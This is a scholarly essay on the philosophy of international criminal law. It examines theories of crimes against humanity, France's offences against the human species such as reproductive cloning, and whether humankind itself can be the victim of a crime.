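Neither dignity nor the five elements explain why the Rome Statute requires an attack on a population and a policy behind it. Luban builds his 2004 theory around those requirements. He argues that people are, in Aristotle's phrase, political animals, who have to live in societies and cannot hold them together without organised power, which can always turn on them. Crimes against humanity, which Luban compares to a cancer, are the extreme form of that danger, in which a state or another organised group persecutes and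 kills the people it ought to protect.

In his view, the crime attacks the victims' humanness because nobody can live a human life outside a political community. It also concerns everyone, because no one can escape the need for political organisation or its dangers, so people everywhere have an interest in suppressing its worst abuses.

The political theorist Richard Vernon independently reached a similar view, and Renzo describes both as accounts of "a perversion of politics". Vernon puts more weight on the resources of a state. Officials can identify people, control the territory they might flee across, and give orders that their neighbours obey. A state needs these powers to protect its inhabitants, but in a crime against humanity its officials use them to attack those inhabitants. In the Netherlands, for example, the German occupiers found Jews with the help of a population register that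 recorded religion. Vernon's account fits Judge Kaul's opinion in the Kenyan case that the organisation behind an attack must resemble a state, while Luban's more easily covers other organised groups.

It is less clear that "political nature" is the right name for what the perpetrators attack. A dictator who closes parliament and bans all parties, but otherwise leaves people alone, seems to attack their political nature more directly than soldiers who massacre a remote village. Yet Article 7 covers the massacre but not the dictator's acts alone. Luban can answer that by "political" he means people's dependence on organised power, not their wish to take part in government. That seems to be what he means, though it brings his theory closer to a theory of security.

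Betrayal also fits some of the clearest cases poorly. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, special units followed the army and began shooting Jews within days. Their victims had never received protection from the German state or looked to it for any. The law of occupation gives invaders a duty to protect people as soon as they control the territory, so one could say the units betrayed that duty. But it would be strange if the wrong done to a man in a Lithuanian town depended on whether the occupation had properly begun.

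On both Luban's and Vernon's accounts, a crime against humanity requires someone to misuse power over someone else. In the childless case, officials could protect every citizen to the end of a long life. Political life would end, but nobody would have turned it against anyone. A political community, like a species, can outlast all its present members. But Luban values the political community because people cannot live without it, which is no reason for it to continue after the people are gone.

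### The enemy of humanity as a member of it

The German jurist Carl Schmitt saw a danger in the kind of thinking that treats people who attack the humanness of others as having forfeited their own. In *The Concept of the Political* (1932), he wrote that humanity as such cannot wage war because it has no enemy, at least not on this planet. In his view, a state that claims to fight for humanity is still fighting another group of human beings, and whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat. He argued that such a state takes the word away from its opponent, so the enemy no longer counts as human and the war can become extremely inhuman.

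Schmitt joined the Nazi Party a year later, so he was hardly a disinterested critic of appeals to humanity, but the danger is real. Lawyers once called pirates enemies of all mankind, and on one reading of that label a pirate was an outlaw anyone could kill. Arendt came uncomfortably close to that reading in the verdict she wrote for Eichmann. She wrote that because he had carried out a policy of not sharing the earth with the Jewish people and others, no member of the human race could be expected to share the earth with him, and that this was the only reason he must hang.

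Luban replies to Schmitt that an international court rejects this exclusion when it tries a mass murderer, because it treats him as a member of humanity who is accountable to humanity. He adds that calling the murderer to account helps to create the moral community to which he answers. Duff shares this hope but points out that it would also require the survivors of an atrocity to regard the perpetrators as fellow members of that community. He thinks the temptation to treat them as outlaws is morally hard to resist.

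Luban answers Schmitt's worry about the enemy better than his suspicion about who gets to speak for humanity. Duff has doubts about this second point too. In a domestic trial, citizens call a fellow citizen to account, and the trial can help repair the civil order they share. Humanity as a whole has no common government or civil order, so Duff doubts that it is the right sort of community to have a criminal law. He suggests that the International Criminal Court speaks instead for a community of nations, which has a proper interest in whether each member protects its own people. Its trials then substitute for the domestic trials that should have taken place, much as a children's home can look after a child whose parents have failed her but cannot give her parental care. Speaking for a community of nations is a smaller claim than speaking for humanity, and so a less obvious target for Schmitt,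 but Duff says he is by no means confident that his proposal works.

In these accounts, the perpetrator must answer to humankind, or to the community of nations, whereas Larry May holds that the crime harms humankind itself. Because answerability does not depend on harm to the community, it is the most flexible idea considered so far. For example, a man who cheats on his taxes has to answer to his fellow citizens even if none of them could show a loss. So if people owed one another a duty to keep humanity going, those who broke it could in principle have to answer to humanity, even if nobody's status had suffered. But neither Duff nor Renzo argues for such a duty, and answerability cannot establish one. Answerability would also work strangely in the childless case, because the last generation would have only each other to answer to.

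### Diversity as part of the human status

For Arendt, genocide attacks human diversity, a feature of the human status that no person can have alone. Benhabib (2009), in *International Law and Human Plurality in the Shadow of Totalitarianism*, traces this claim to Arendt's idea of plurality, which combines likeness and difference. People are alike in being human, so they can talk to one another and build institutions together, but no one is the same as anybody else "who ever lived, lives, or will live". Arendt thought people would have no need for politics if they were endless copies of one model.

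Plurality also makes a shared world possible. Arendt held that a thing is real only if it can be seen from many sides, which requires a plurality of people or peoples. If one people fishes a river and another worships it, together they see more sides of it than either sees alone. When killers annihilate a people, they also permanently destroy an aspect of the common world, for themselves as well as for the survivors.

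This would explain why genocide is worse than killing the same number of people at random, and why it concerns people who never met the victims. Raphael Lemkin, the Polish Jewish lawyer who introduced the word "genocide" in 1944, gave a different explanation. He emphasised the contributions that a destroyed nation would never make, and asked his readers to imagine a world in which the Poles had not produced Copernicus or Chopin. Benhabib wonders whether this implies a ranking of cultures by their contributions. She also observes that people are born into the groups Lemkin describes, while Arendt's groups form when people act together. For Arendt, a group is valuable because its members reveal a new outlook on the world, even if it has produced no great scientists or composers.

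Arendt's version is more attractive, but it would be hard to write into a statute. The Genocide Convention does not protect resistance movements or trade unions, which can be groups in her sense, but it does protect a nationality that people merely inherit, which is a weaker example of what she valued. Benhabib concedes that the concept may be too volatile for a jurist.

Luban (2015), in *Arendt on the Crime of Crimes*, concludes that Arendt tried and failed to explain why groups matter beyond the worth of their members. On his reading, she thinks identifying with a group makes sense only as political resistance to persecution. She said in a 1964 interview that a person attacked as a Jew must defend herself as a Jew. But if a group identity gets its value from resistance to an attack, that value cannot explain why the attack was such a great wrong. Luban ends with the trial of the Bosnian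 Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, at which a defence witness quoted "Mrs. Hannah Arendt, a prominent philosopher" to explain how he had become a radical nationalist.

Benhabib's reading partly saves Arendt's view, since an outlook on the world can be valuable before anybody attacks the people who share it. But it also covers more than a theory of genocide needs, because each person's perspective is unique and every murder destroys one. Genocide destroys many, along with whatever the victims could see only together. That may well be a difference of degree, in which case Arendt's view is closer to Renzo's than one would expect.

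### A world without people

Suppose that killers destroy one people after another until a single uniform people is left. That world has lost diversity in Arendt's sense. If the last people then dies out too, it is much less obvious that diversity suffers a further loss. Arendt treated plurality as one of the conditions under which human beings live on earth. On this reading, a world without human beings lacks people, but it does not fail to meet a condition of their lives.

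Her remarks about perspectives, however, suggest that if the end of one people destroys part of the common world, the end of all peoples would destroy the whole of it. She also wrote in *The Human Condition* (1958) that we share this world with those who came before us and those who will come after, and that people cannot build a public space for one generation only. In the childless case, the last generation would know that nobody was coming after it. On Arendt's view, that generation would have good reason to regard the end of the common world as a loss, even if all its members were content with their own lives. Her account comes closer than any other considered here to identifying a value that belongs to the species.

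A loss is still far from a crime. Arendt condemned Eichmann for acting as though he and his superiors had a right to determine who should and should not inhabit the world. A couple who decide against having children claim no such right, because they deny nobody a place on earth. If a whole generation makes that choice, the result is that no one inhabits the world after it, but the generation has excluded nobody, whereas the Nazis excluded people who were already there. Arendt's definition of plurality includes future people, but only those who will actually live, and there will be none after the last generation.

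Languages already disappear in a comparable way. When a language's last speaker dies in old age, a way of seeing the world may be lost with her, and linguists are right to mourn it. They would call it a crime only if someone had killed the other speakers or forced them to give up the language. Arendt's argument explains why the disappearance of a perspective is sad, and why destroying one by violence is worse than the killings taken separately, but it does not make a disappearance that nobody forced an attack.

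Arendt wrote about beings of one species who speak to each other, and it did not occur to her that anything else might take part. But if a common world needs many points of view, it is not obvious that all of them must belong to *Homo sapiens*. AI systems might or might not have points of view. Altered descendants very probably would, and if their ancestors had modified them in many different ways, there might be more diversity after the change than before it. Arendt would have had reason to object if every descendant were designed as a copy of one model, whether or not the copies were *Homo sapiens*.

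## What do laws on crimes against the human species protect?

Since 2004, France has made it a crime to cause the birth of a child who is a genetic copy of somebody else. The Penal Code classes this as a crime against the human species, a category that appears in neither the Nuremberg Charter nor the Rome Statute. Despite the category's name, it isn't obvious that the law protects the species, because the ministers and members of parliament who defended the new crime talked mostly about the cloned child.

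### The French offences

France added protection of the human species to its Civil Code in 1994, through a law on respect for the human body. Article 16-4 of the *Code civil*, as published on Legifrance, the official online source, forbids anyone to harm the integrity of the human species. It also bans eugenic practices that aim to organise the selection of persons. Changing genetic characteristics in order to modify someone's descendants is banned too, with an exception for research on disease. The government said it aimed to protect "the genetic heritage and, through it, the human species", according to the report on the bill by the Sénat, the upper house of parliament.

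The 1994 legislation did not deal with cloning, which nobody then thought possible in humans. That view changed in February 1997, when Scottish researchers announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult's cell. In December 2002 the Raelians, a small religious movement, claimed without proof that a cloned baby had been born. By August 2004 parliament had added a ban on reproductive cloning to Article 16-4 and a new group of offences to the Penal Code.

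There are two main offences. Article 214-1 punishes anyone who carries out a eugenic practice that aims to organise the selection of persons. Article 214-2 punishes any intervention intended to bring about the birth of a child genetically identical to another person, living or dead. Legifrance's *Code pénal* (2019) sets the maximum for each at thirty years in prison and a fine of 7.5 million euros. The prison term rises to life if an organised gang commits either offence. Thirty years is also the maximum for an ordinary murder.

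These offences share a title of the code with crimes against humanity but have their own subtitle. The title is in Book II, which covers offences against persons, so the code classifies crimes against the species as crimes against persons.

The choice of offences is also odd if the purpose is to keep the species as it is. A clone has a set of genes that somebody has already had, whereas an embryo with edited genes may pass something new to all its descendants. Article 16-4 prohibits that kind of editing, but neither crime's definition mentions it.

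### Why legislators chose a new name

In April 2003 the deputy Jean-Pierre Brard asked the foreign minister, in *Question écrite n° 17056*, to propose adding reproductive cloning to Article 7 of the Rome Statute. The minister replied in June that cloning was unquestionably an attack on the human person and on human dignity, and in that respect came close to a crime against humanity. But he said it was not a "massive and systematic attack against a population", so the government's bill created a separate category. He also said that states could not hold a conference to amend the Statute before July 2009. They held one in Kampala in 2010 and added nothing about cloning.

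The reply misstates Article 7 slightly, since an attack need only be widespread or systematic, and a state that cloned people according to a plan might meet that condition. It would still be hard to identify a population under attack, because the patients of a cloning clinic are volunteers and the children do not exist when the doctors begin.

Legislators also wanted the crime to rank above ordinary medical offences. In January 2003, the deputy Alain Claeys asked about the government's plans in *Question au Gouvernement n° 318*. The health minister, Jean-François Mattei, announced an offence that would rank between crimes against humanity and crimes against the person, and promised that it would have no limitation period. Parliament eventually set a limitation period of thirty years, so crimes against humanity remain the only crimes that French prosecutors can pursue indefinitely.

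For cloning, the thirty-year limitation period begins only when the child comes of age. French law has a similar rule for sexual crimes against minors, who may need time before they can speak about what happened to them. The delay implies that the cloned child is also a victim, because there would be no reason to wait for the child to grow up if the species were the only one.

The treatment of cloned embryos also suggests that the child matters most. Under the code, cloning is a crime against the species only when someone intends a child to be born. Making a cloned embryo for medical purposes is a lesser offence. In 2006 the health ministry told the deputy Pierre Morel-A-L'Huissier that it carried up to seven years in prison (*Question écrite n° 101991*).

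In June 2004, shortly before the final vote, a Sénat report described cloning as a fundamental attack on the rights of the human person. In *Pénaliser les violations des droits de l'homme ?*, Lochak (2019) notes that the international texts of 1997 and 1998 on the human genome and on cloning also condemn the practice as contrary to human dignity, but do not call it a crime against humanity. She complains that dignity has become a catch-all in French criminal law, which now also uses it to explain the offences of discrimination and pimping.

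French legislators seem to have chosen the name because the existing category did not fit and they wanted one that sounded nearly as grave, though the crime may still have something to do with the species. China, by contrast, criminalised implanting cloned or gene-edited embryos in 2020 as an offence against public health, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

### A treaty to preserve the human species

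The health law specialists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi had already argued for the classification that France rejected. In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), they proposed a Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. States that joined would make it a crime to start a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo or reproductive cells that carried deliberate, inheritable genetic changes. They described these species-altering procedures as crimes against humanity of an unusual kind.

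They based their argument on human rights, which they thought people can claim against each other because they all belong to one species. Cloning would alter that species by replacing sexual reproduction with asexual copying, and inheritable modification could eventually produce "posthumans" who would not belong to it. Posthumans might regard ordinary people as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter, and ordinary people might attack first out of fear. They argued that no scientist, company or single country has the authority to run that risk for everyone else, so the ban should stand until a body that represents all of humanity lifts it.

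The philosopher Nick Bostrom answered them in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005). He pointed out that societies already contain people of very unequal strength and intelligence, and that laws and institutions stop the stronger from enslaving or killing the weaker. He also doubted that there would be two separate species, and expected a continuum of people with different modifications, overlapping with unmodified people. Elizabeth Fenton, in *Genetic Enhancement – A Threat to Human Rights?* (2008), objected that an appeal to human rights has to identify an actual violation, which Annas had not done.

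Bostrom's trust in institutions is only partly reassuring, because crimes against humanity typically happen when institutions themselves attack people. But the same history also weakens the treaty's first premise, since belonging to the same species as the Nazis did not protect the people they murdered. And if ordinary people might massacre posthumans, the law should obviously punish the killers. Preventing posthumans from being born because they might be massacred follows the same reasoning as forbidding a hated minority to have children because its neighbours might attack them.

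The argument about authority is more persuasive. People have a reasonable claim to be consulted about a change that would affect everybody and that nobody could undo. But that claim belongs to each living person and has little to do with the species. It would apply equally to a scheme for cooling the climate. The prospect of genocide also concerns individual victims, so most of the case for preserving the species rests on what might happen to people.

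### A healthy clone

An example can help to separate the goods that such laws might protect, but it has to assume that cloning is safe, which it is not. In a 2003 report for the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, the deputy Pierre-Louis Fagniez noted that most cloned animal pregnancies failed and that researchers had seen serious abnormalities. Given these risks, a doctor who tried to clone a person would be experimenting recklessly on a woman and a future child, and people could object on that ground without a theory about the species.

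Suppose reproductive cloning has become as safe as ordinary conception. A man produces no sperm, and he and his wife want a child genetically related to them. A doctor places the nucleus of one of his skin cells in one of her eggs, and she gives birth to a healthy boy. The boy has nearly all of his father's genes and a little of his mother's DNA from the egg. His parents love him and tell him early how he came about.

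In France, a doctor who helped a couple have a cloned son could go to prison for thirty years, and the father could go for ten if he supplied the cell. Prosecutors could charge the doctor until the son turned forty-eight. The parents' consent would make no difference. The law might protect any of at least five things: the existence of the species, its genetic composition, unplanned descent, the freedom and equality of future persons, or public morality.

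### The existence and genetic composition of the species

The boy's birth does not threaten the existence of the species, since it adds a member. If everyone reproduced by cloning for many generations, a new disease might spread more easily among people with so little genetic variety. But the law already protects those people's interest in staying alive. Only the continuation of the species, apart from what happens to any of its members, cannot be described as an interest of individual people. Neither French offence protects that continuation, and a population that stopped having children would commit neither.

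The boy barely affects the composition of the species either. His birth mostly repeats an existing combination of genes, while an ordinary birth produces a new combination and usually several dozen new mutations. The word "integrity" also fits poorly, because it suggests an original condition that somebody could damage, and human genes have never stopped changing. After people in several parts of the world began keeping cattle, a genetic trait that lets adults digest milk spread among their descendants, and nobody thinks those farmers harmed the species.

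French law does little to protect genetic composition. In July 1994 the Constitutional Council ruled that no constitutional principle protects the human genetic heritage. Couples who are very likely to pass on a grave and incurable disease may have their embryos tested and only the unaffected ones implanted. If enough couples do this, the disease will become rarer, as it would under a state breeding programme. The couples act lawfully, but the organisers of such a programme would face thirty years in prison, presumably because of the power they would have over other people.

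Not everyone accepts that account of eugenics. At a hearing of the Assemblée nationale on bioethics, one witness argued that the wish to improve the species, not authoritarian violence, defines eugenics. The Conseil d'État, which advises the French government on legislation, warned in 2009 that eugenics could result from many separate decisions by parents who all wanted the same sort of child. This worry is reasonable, but the most obvious victims would again be individuals, such as disabled people who would live among fewer people like themselves and might find less support.

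People also have an interest in being able to have children with one another, and they might lose that ability if modified groups became too genetically different. No individual interest seems to capture the wish that the human genome should stay roughly as it is, even if everyone born after the change were healthy, fertile and content.

A defender of these goods could object that one clone is an unfair test. A single forged banknote doesn't damage a currency, but the law punishes forgery because the currency would collapse if everybody did it. That is a fair point about collective goods in general, but the defender would still have to say what had gone wrong in a world where cloning was common. If the answer is epidemics, or a despised class of copies, individuals have complaints. If nobody has such a complaint, only the population's altered composition is left, and why that matters is no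 easier to explain for millions of people than for one boy.

### Unplanned descent

The boy's birth does clearly infringe the third good. Fagniez began his case against cloning by observing that everyone normally owes their existence to two people, neither of whom could have produced a child alone. Their genes then recombine at random, so nobody can predict the result. The geneticist Axel Kahn, who sat on the French national ethics committee, argued in *Nature* in 1997 that this lottery is a child's main protection against biological plans that other people, including parents, might have for it.

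The first version of the French bill would have protected sexual descent directly. It prohibited causing the birth of a child who did not come directly from a woman's egg and a man's sperm. The government then changed the definition to cover a child genetically identical to another person. In its answer to the deputy Édouard Leveau (*Question écrite n° 10281*), it explained that people who wanted to clone were trying more to replicate an individual than to avoid sexual reproduction. A deputy tried to restore the first definition in committee but failed.

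The two definitions would cover different children. A doctor might split an embryo, implant one half, and freeze the other to implant ten years later. The second child would come from an egg and a sperm but would be genetically identical to an older sibling, so only the second definition would apply. If scientists learned to make sperm from a woman's cells, two women could have a child covered by the first definition but not the second. By choosing the second, parliament shifted the focus of the offence from how human beings descend from one another to the copying of a particular person.

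Part of the case for unplanned descent is about the child. A boy cloned from his father would be both his son and, in a sense, his much younger twin. Fagniez feared that such a child could find no place in the order of generations and would see his own future in his father's ageing. The philosopher Hans Jonas had argued in the 1970s that people have a right not to know too much about how their genes will turn out, because they need that ignorance to find out for themselves who they are.

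The British philosopher John Harris, one of the best-known critics of cloning bans, replied that identical twins, who occur in roughly one of every 270 pregnancies, already share their genes without any loss of dignity. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because ordinary twins grow up together and neither has seen the other's life in advance. Dan Brock, an American philosopher who wrote on cloning for a US government commission in 1997, thought that a clone, as a later twin, would still have a future as open as anyone's, since genes do not fix a life, though the clone might wrongly believe otherwise. That false belief could be harmful, but parents and teachers could correct it, and it is a weak reason to imprison a doctor for thirty years.

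If the boy turns out to be untroubled, the only thing left to protect is the value of a world in which every life begins with two people and an element of chance. Someone may sincerely care about that, as others care about marriage or burial customs. But this value belongs to a human practice, and no particular person loses anything when a family departs from that practice.

### Habermas on freedom and equality

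The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas tried to show that the role of chance in conception matters to people's standing as free and equal. In a 1998 essay, he compared cloning to slavery because in both, one person claims a power over another that nobody should have. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), he developed a broader argument against parents selecting or designing their children's genes.

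According to Habermas, people need to be able to regard their lives as their own to shape and themselves as the equals of everyone else. He thought both attitudes depend on having begun life in a way that no other person controlled, an idea he took from Arendt, who saw each birth as a new beginning. A girl whose parents push her to become a pianist can argue with them at fifteen and give up the piano. If they chose her genes for music, the choice was complete before she existed, and she can neither contest it with them nor undo it. She can also never choose their genes, so she and her parents are not equals in this respect. Habermas allowed genetic treatment for serious diseases, because parents may assume that the child would agree to it.

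He also argued that people can treat one another as equals only if they understand themselves as members of one species who all came into the world without being designed. He called this shared understanding an ethics of the species. A general practice of designing children might destroy it, though a few cases would not.

It is unclear how strongly this argument applies to the boy. His parents determined almost all his genes in one decision, which is more than anyone designing a single trait would do. But they used the father's cell because the father was infertile, and they have no plan for the boy's life. A father who cloned himself so that the child would complete his unfinished musical career would fit Habermas's description much better. The non-identity problem also arises, because the boy would not exist without the cloning. Habermas can reply that his argument is about the relations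 between people, not how well off they are.

Two objections are harder to answer. The American philosopher Michael Sandel, who also opposes designing children, pointed out in *The Case Against Perfection* (2007) that a child whose genes come from chance didn't choose them any more than a designed child did. Habermas could answer that being subject to chance is different from being subject to another person, and that seems right. Nicholas Agar argued in *Liberal Eugenics* (2004) that if parents may influence a child's abilities through upbringing, they may often do so through genes too. Upbringing can also be irrevocable, since a first language shapes a child's mind for life without the child's consent.

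Freedom and equality are interests that each future person would have, so this part of Habermas's argument does not need to appeal to the species. The ethics of the species would be a collective good, like the administration of justice. If Habermas were right that moral equality depends on this ethics, even someone who accepts collective goods only where they serve individuals could recognise it as one. But he gave little evidence that it does. Millions of people have been conceived in a laboratory, and others do not seem to find it harder to treat them as equals, although their genes still came from chance.

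### Public morality and the liberal case

If nobody can say whom the boy's birth injures, perhaps the law expresses what most people find intolerable. The government's reply to Leveau supports this reading. It mentioned the universal moral indignation that the Raelians' announcement had aroused and described cloning as a crime that touches the foundations of human civilisation. Lochak observes that criminal penalties have a symbolic function as well as a deterrent one, because they stigmatise conduct and remind a society of its values. This would help explain why France has a thirty-year sentence for an act nobody is known to have committed.

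In the best-known defence of this approach, *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), the American bioethicist Leon Kass argued that revulsion at cloning can contain an understanding that people cannot fully put into words. That may sometimes be true, but many people once felt the same revulsion at fertilisation in a laboratory and at sex between men. On Roxin's account of legal goods, moral disapproval alone cannot justify a prohibition. Public morality could count as an individual interest only if people had a right not to be upset by what strangers do in private, and such a right would leave people very little private life.

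Liberal critics also argue that cloning could help some people. John Robertson, an American law professor who defended reproductive freedom, argued that it might be the only way for some infertile couples to have a child genetically related to them. That wish is a real interest of identifiable people, and a law that overrides it needs to protect something of comparable importance. Liberals can still support a ban for as long as the procedure is dangerous, and they can support punishing a state or company that breeds people for its own purposes. They could therefore keep much of what French law prohibits, but they would rename the crime and make the penalty take account of whether anybody was hurt.

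The crime's name could itself do some harm to a cloned child. Fagniez insisted that condemning cloning would not mean condemning the child, who would have the same inalienable rights as any other human being. But he also thought that announcing this in advance could be dangerous, because people might then come to accept cloning. The boy in the example would grow up with both messages, and if he read the Penal Code he would find his own conception listed as a crime against the human species.

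## Can the human species be the victim of a crime?

An offence can be named after something that is not its victim. Theft, for example, is a crime against property, but its victim is the owner. In the ordinary sense, a victim is somebody whose interests the offender has wrongly set back. The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm in roughly this way in *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law* (1984–88), his four-volume study of what a state may punish. By this definition, the human species can be a victim only if things can go better or worse for the species itself.

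To be the victim of a crime, the human species would need somebody to speak for it, since victims can complain, forgive and consent. When a person is murdered, the family and the state can still pursue the case. If an offender destroyed all of humankind, no human being would remain to do that.

### The living, added together

"The species" may simply mean the eight billion or so people now alive. This victim is easy to recognise, since a company that destroyed the ozone layer would injure nearly all of them, and any of them could complain. But the harm to the species would then be only the sum of the injuries to each person. Anastasopoulou, writing in the collection by Bergsmo and colleagues, similarly argues that many identical individual legal goods do not add up to a collective one. If a gang steals a thousand bicycles, it commits a thousand thefts, with no additional theft from cyclists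 as a group.

Living people can also consent individually. In the childless case they have all consented, and when the last of them dies, nobody counted in the total has suffered a setback.

### May's club

The American philosopher Larry May made the best-known argument that crimes against humanity harm humanity itself. In *The International Harm Principle*, a chapter of his book *Crimes Against Humanity* (2005), he asks which norms are important enough that violating them justifies an international trial. His answer relies on two principles.

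Under the security principle, a state that attacks the physical security or subsistence of its own people, or is unable or unwilling to protect them, loses its right to keep outsiders from intervening. That might justify sending food convoys or even soldiers across a border. May thinks putting an individual on trial needs a further reason, because the defendant may lose decades of liberty. That reason comes from the international harm principle, under which international courts should prosecute only serious harm to the international community or to humanity. A prosecutor would normally show such harm by proving that the offender chose the victims for a characteristic they share with others, such as their religion, or that a state or similar body took part.

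A man who kills his business partner over money has a quarrel with that particular partner, but a militiaman who kills a stranger at a roadblock because of the ethnic group on his identity card would have killed anyone with the same entry. May thinks the second kind of killing harms humanity because the stranger stands in for others, and a killer who ignores everything individual about him attacks something people have in common. May compares humanity to a club, whose members can have an interest in how the club fares as well as private interests.

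A year before May's book, Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman objected in *A Defense of International Criminal Law* (2004) that harm to the victims' humanity is not harm to humanity itself. The militiaman attacks the stranger's humanness by denying that the stranger is fully human, but it does not follow that humankind is worse off, just as insulting a teacher's intelligence does not leave the world with less intelligence. A lone racist who murders one person also chooses his victim by group, and it is hard to say how this harms people on other continents. May could answer that other members of the group now have reason to be afraid. They do, but that is a harm to those members rather than to humanity as a whole.

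Altman and Wellman defended international trials without appealing to harm to humanity. They argued that a state forfeits its claim to be left alone when violations of basic rights on its territory become widespread or systematic. Altman criticised May's idea again in *The Persistent Fiction of Harm to Humanity* (2006), and Renzo concluded in *A criticism of the international harm principle* that the principle cannot adequately account for crimes against humanity. These critics seem to be right. May's harm to humanity also always arises from harm to some individual, so even a successful version of his argument would not show that the species can be injured separately from its members.

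The club comparison is still useful because clubs have interests in a fairly ordinary sense. A chess club can go bankrupt while all its members remain rich, because it has rules, officers and a bank account, which determine what belongs to the club and who may speak for it. Humankind differs from a club in that it has no officers and people don't apply to join it.

A club's members can also vote unanimously to close it, sell the chess sets and divide the money without wronging the club. In English law, a members' club ceases to exist when only one member is left, because a person cannot associate with himself. On this model, the childless case looks like a unanimous decision to dissolve.

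### A community of the dead, the living and the unborn

Some communities, unlike a chess club, seem to include more than their present members. In 1790 the politician Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those yet to be born. One generation can let down such a partnership, for example by using up a forest that its grandparents planted for its grandchildren.

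Unborn members of the species can have representatives, too. In 1993 the Supreme Court of the Philippines allowed a group of children to challenge logging licences on behalf of their own and future generations. Wales has a commissioner who represents the interests of future generations. These representatives speak for people who will very probably exist and need things such as forests.

In the childless case, there are no future people. Feinberg considered almost exactly this case in his 1974 essay *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*. He thought that future people can have claims on us now because they will have interests once they exist, but that nobody has a right to come into existence. If the whole species decided to have no more children, he wrote, that would be a tragedy but would violate no one's rights.

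That leaves only the living and the dead in the partnership, and the dead are more plausible victims than they may seem. Feinberg came to accept that events after a person's death can defeat interests she had while alive. A woman who left money to teach village children to read presumably wanted the village to keep having children. If people stop having children, her project fails without her consent.

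But the law limits how far the dead can bind the living. Under the traditional common-law rule against perpetuities, a person could control her property for no longer than the lifetime of someone already alive, plus twenty-one years. It would be strange if a woman who could not control her house for two centuries could oblige her descendants to keep having children forever. Her disappointed hopes may be a reason to hesitate, but they hardly make her the victim of a crime.

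### A line of descent

The human species might instead be a biological lineage, the sense that best fits the idea of a crime against the human species. The biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued in the 1970s that a species is a particular historical thing with a beginning and an end, rather than a class of creatures with similar traits. On that view, the human species is a definite thing that could end if people stopped reproducing.

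In his 1974 essay, Feinberg wrote that individual elephants can have interests but their species cannot, because a collection has no wants or expectations of its own. The American environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston disagreed. He regarded a species as a form of life that maintains itself through its members, and called its extinction a kind of "superkilling" that destroys the form as well as the individuals.

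A lineage can be more or less likely to last. McKinnon (2017), in *Endangering Humanity*, notes that early *Homo sapiens* may once have numbered only 2,000 to 5,000. Disease or an environmental disaster could easily have wiped them out, although no such event was imminent. This does not show that the species itself was doing badly, if each of its members was well fed. A campfire can also be close to going out, but that matters only to the people trying to keep warm. Rolston can reply that a species, unlike a fire, has evolved ways of keeping itself going. But those ways belong to individual organisms, which seek food and mates for themselves, and a species can survive without any of its members aiming at its survival.

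The lineage view also has an awkward result in the altered-descendants case. When one species gradually turns into another, palaeontologists sometimes call it pseudoextinction, because the old name no longer applies but the line has not ended. If the lineage is the victim, people who slowly modify their biological descendants may not have harmed it. Anyone who objects to this change on the species' behalf must value the present human form, which is an even less likely victim than a lineage. Descendants who merged with machines would be harder to classify, because biologists have no settled rule for a line that continues partly outside biology.

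The human species cannot appoint anyone to speak for it. Anyone who claims to speak for it will be one of its members, with their own opinions about how people ought to live and reproduce.

### Humankind as a legal subject

Lawyers might reply that a legal person does not need feelings. A company has none, but it can own property and sue. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person and provided for two people to act in its name. Legislators could presumably do the same for humankind.

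International law has already taken some steps in that direction. The deep seabed lies beyond the territory of any state, and the Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) makes it and its minerals the common heritage of mankind. All rights in the minerals belong to "mankind as a whole", and the International Seabed Authority, whose members are states, acts on mankind's behalf. A company that mined there without permission would infringe humankind's rights. A UNESCO declaration of 1997 calls the human genome the heritage of humanity "in a symbolic sense", and the German lawyer Jens Kersten discusses it in *Das Klonen von Menschen* (2004), where he asks whether humankind is a legal subject.

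The International Criminal Court has also come close to compensating humankind. In 2017 it ordered Ahmad al-Faqi al-Mahdi, a member of an armed Islamist group, to pay reparations for destroying mausoleums in Timbuktu. Most of the award was for the people of the city, but the judges also awarded one symbolic euro to the international community, to be paid to UNESCO. The sum suggests that they recognised a loss beyond Timbuktu but did not know how to measure it.

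The most direct proposal came from a group led by the French lawyer and former environment minister Corinne Lepage. At President François Hollande's request, it drafted a *Universal Declaration of the Rights of Humankind* in 2015, before the Paris climate conference. The draft, which is not a treaty, gives rights to humankind as well as to its members, and one of its principles is the continuity of humankind's existence. That would protect the survival of the species itself, or at least protect it from reckless environmental damage, the group's main concern. But the draft also gives humankind a right to choose its own destiny. This right conflicts with the principle in the childless case, because humankind could presumably choose to end, and someone would have to overrule it in its own name to prevent that.

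That problem of representation arises well before extinction. Le Bris (2019), in *L'humanité, victime ou promesse d'un destin commun ?*, warns that references to humanity can conceal conflicts between states as well as overcome them. She cites a 1988 convention, which never came into force, that invoked the interest of mankind while setting up a system for mining in Antarctica. The explorer Jacques Cousteau campaigned against it, and he could have claimed to speak for humankind with at least as much justification as the governments.

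Le Bris thinks that crimes against humanity have a collective victim, humankind, as well as individual victims. But she says that the prohibition protects the integrity of humankind, meaning its unity and each of its parts, and not the continuation of the species.

Legislators can make almost anything a legal person, so that status does little to prove that something can be a victim. They made companies legal persons because this was useful to people, and they may close a company without harming anyone if its creditors and workers are content. Making humankind a legal person would also be useful for protecting the seabed. But after the last human had died, this legal person would have no representatives and no court to appear in, and it's hard to see what it would have lost beyond what individual people had lost.

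### Roxin's test and the survival of the species

A crime does not need a victim in this sense. Perjury can be a crime even when the lie hurts nobody, because the administration of justice is a collective good. The German lawyer Michael Köhler distinguishes goods that the whole international community accepts, such as an individual's life, from goods that belong to that community, such as international peace. If the survival of the species is a legal good, it would have to be more like international peace than like an individual's life.

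Anastasopoulou warns against vague collective goods, such as public confidence in the authorities, and insists that lawyers must be able to say what would count as damage to a collective good. The survival of the species would at least meet that requirement. It would be damaged if, for instance, too few people remained to reproduce or a poison made everyone infertile.

It is hard to explain what the species' survival is for. Roxin's definition starts from what individuals and their state need, and people now alive need younger people. A woman of eighty in a world where nobody is under sixty might have no nurse, no bus driver and no one to repair the heating. Roxin's definition clearly covers the services she relies on. But she needs them only while she is alive, and if machines could provide them, she would not need anyone to be born.

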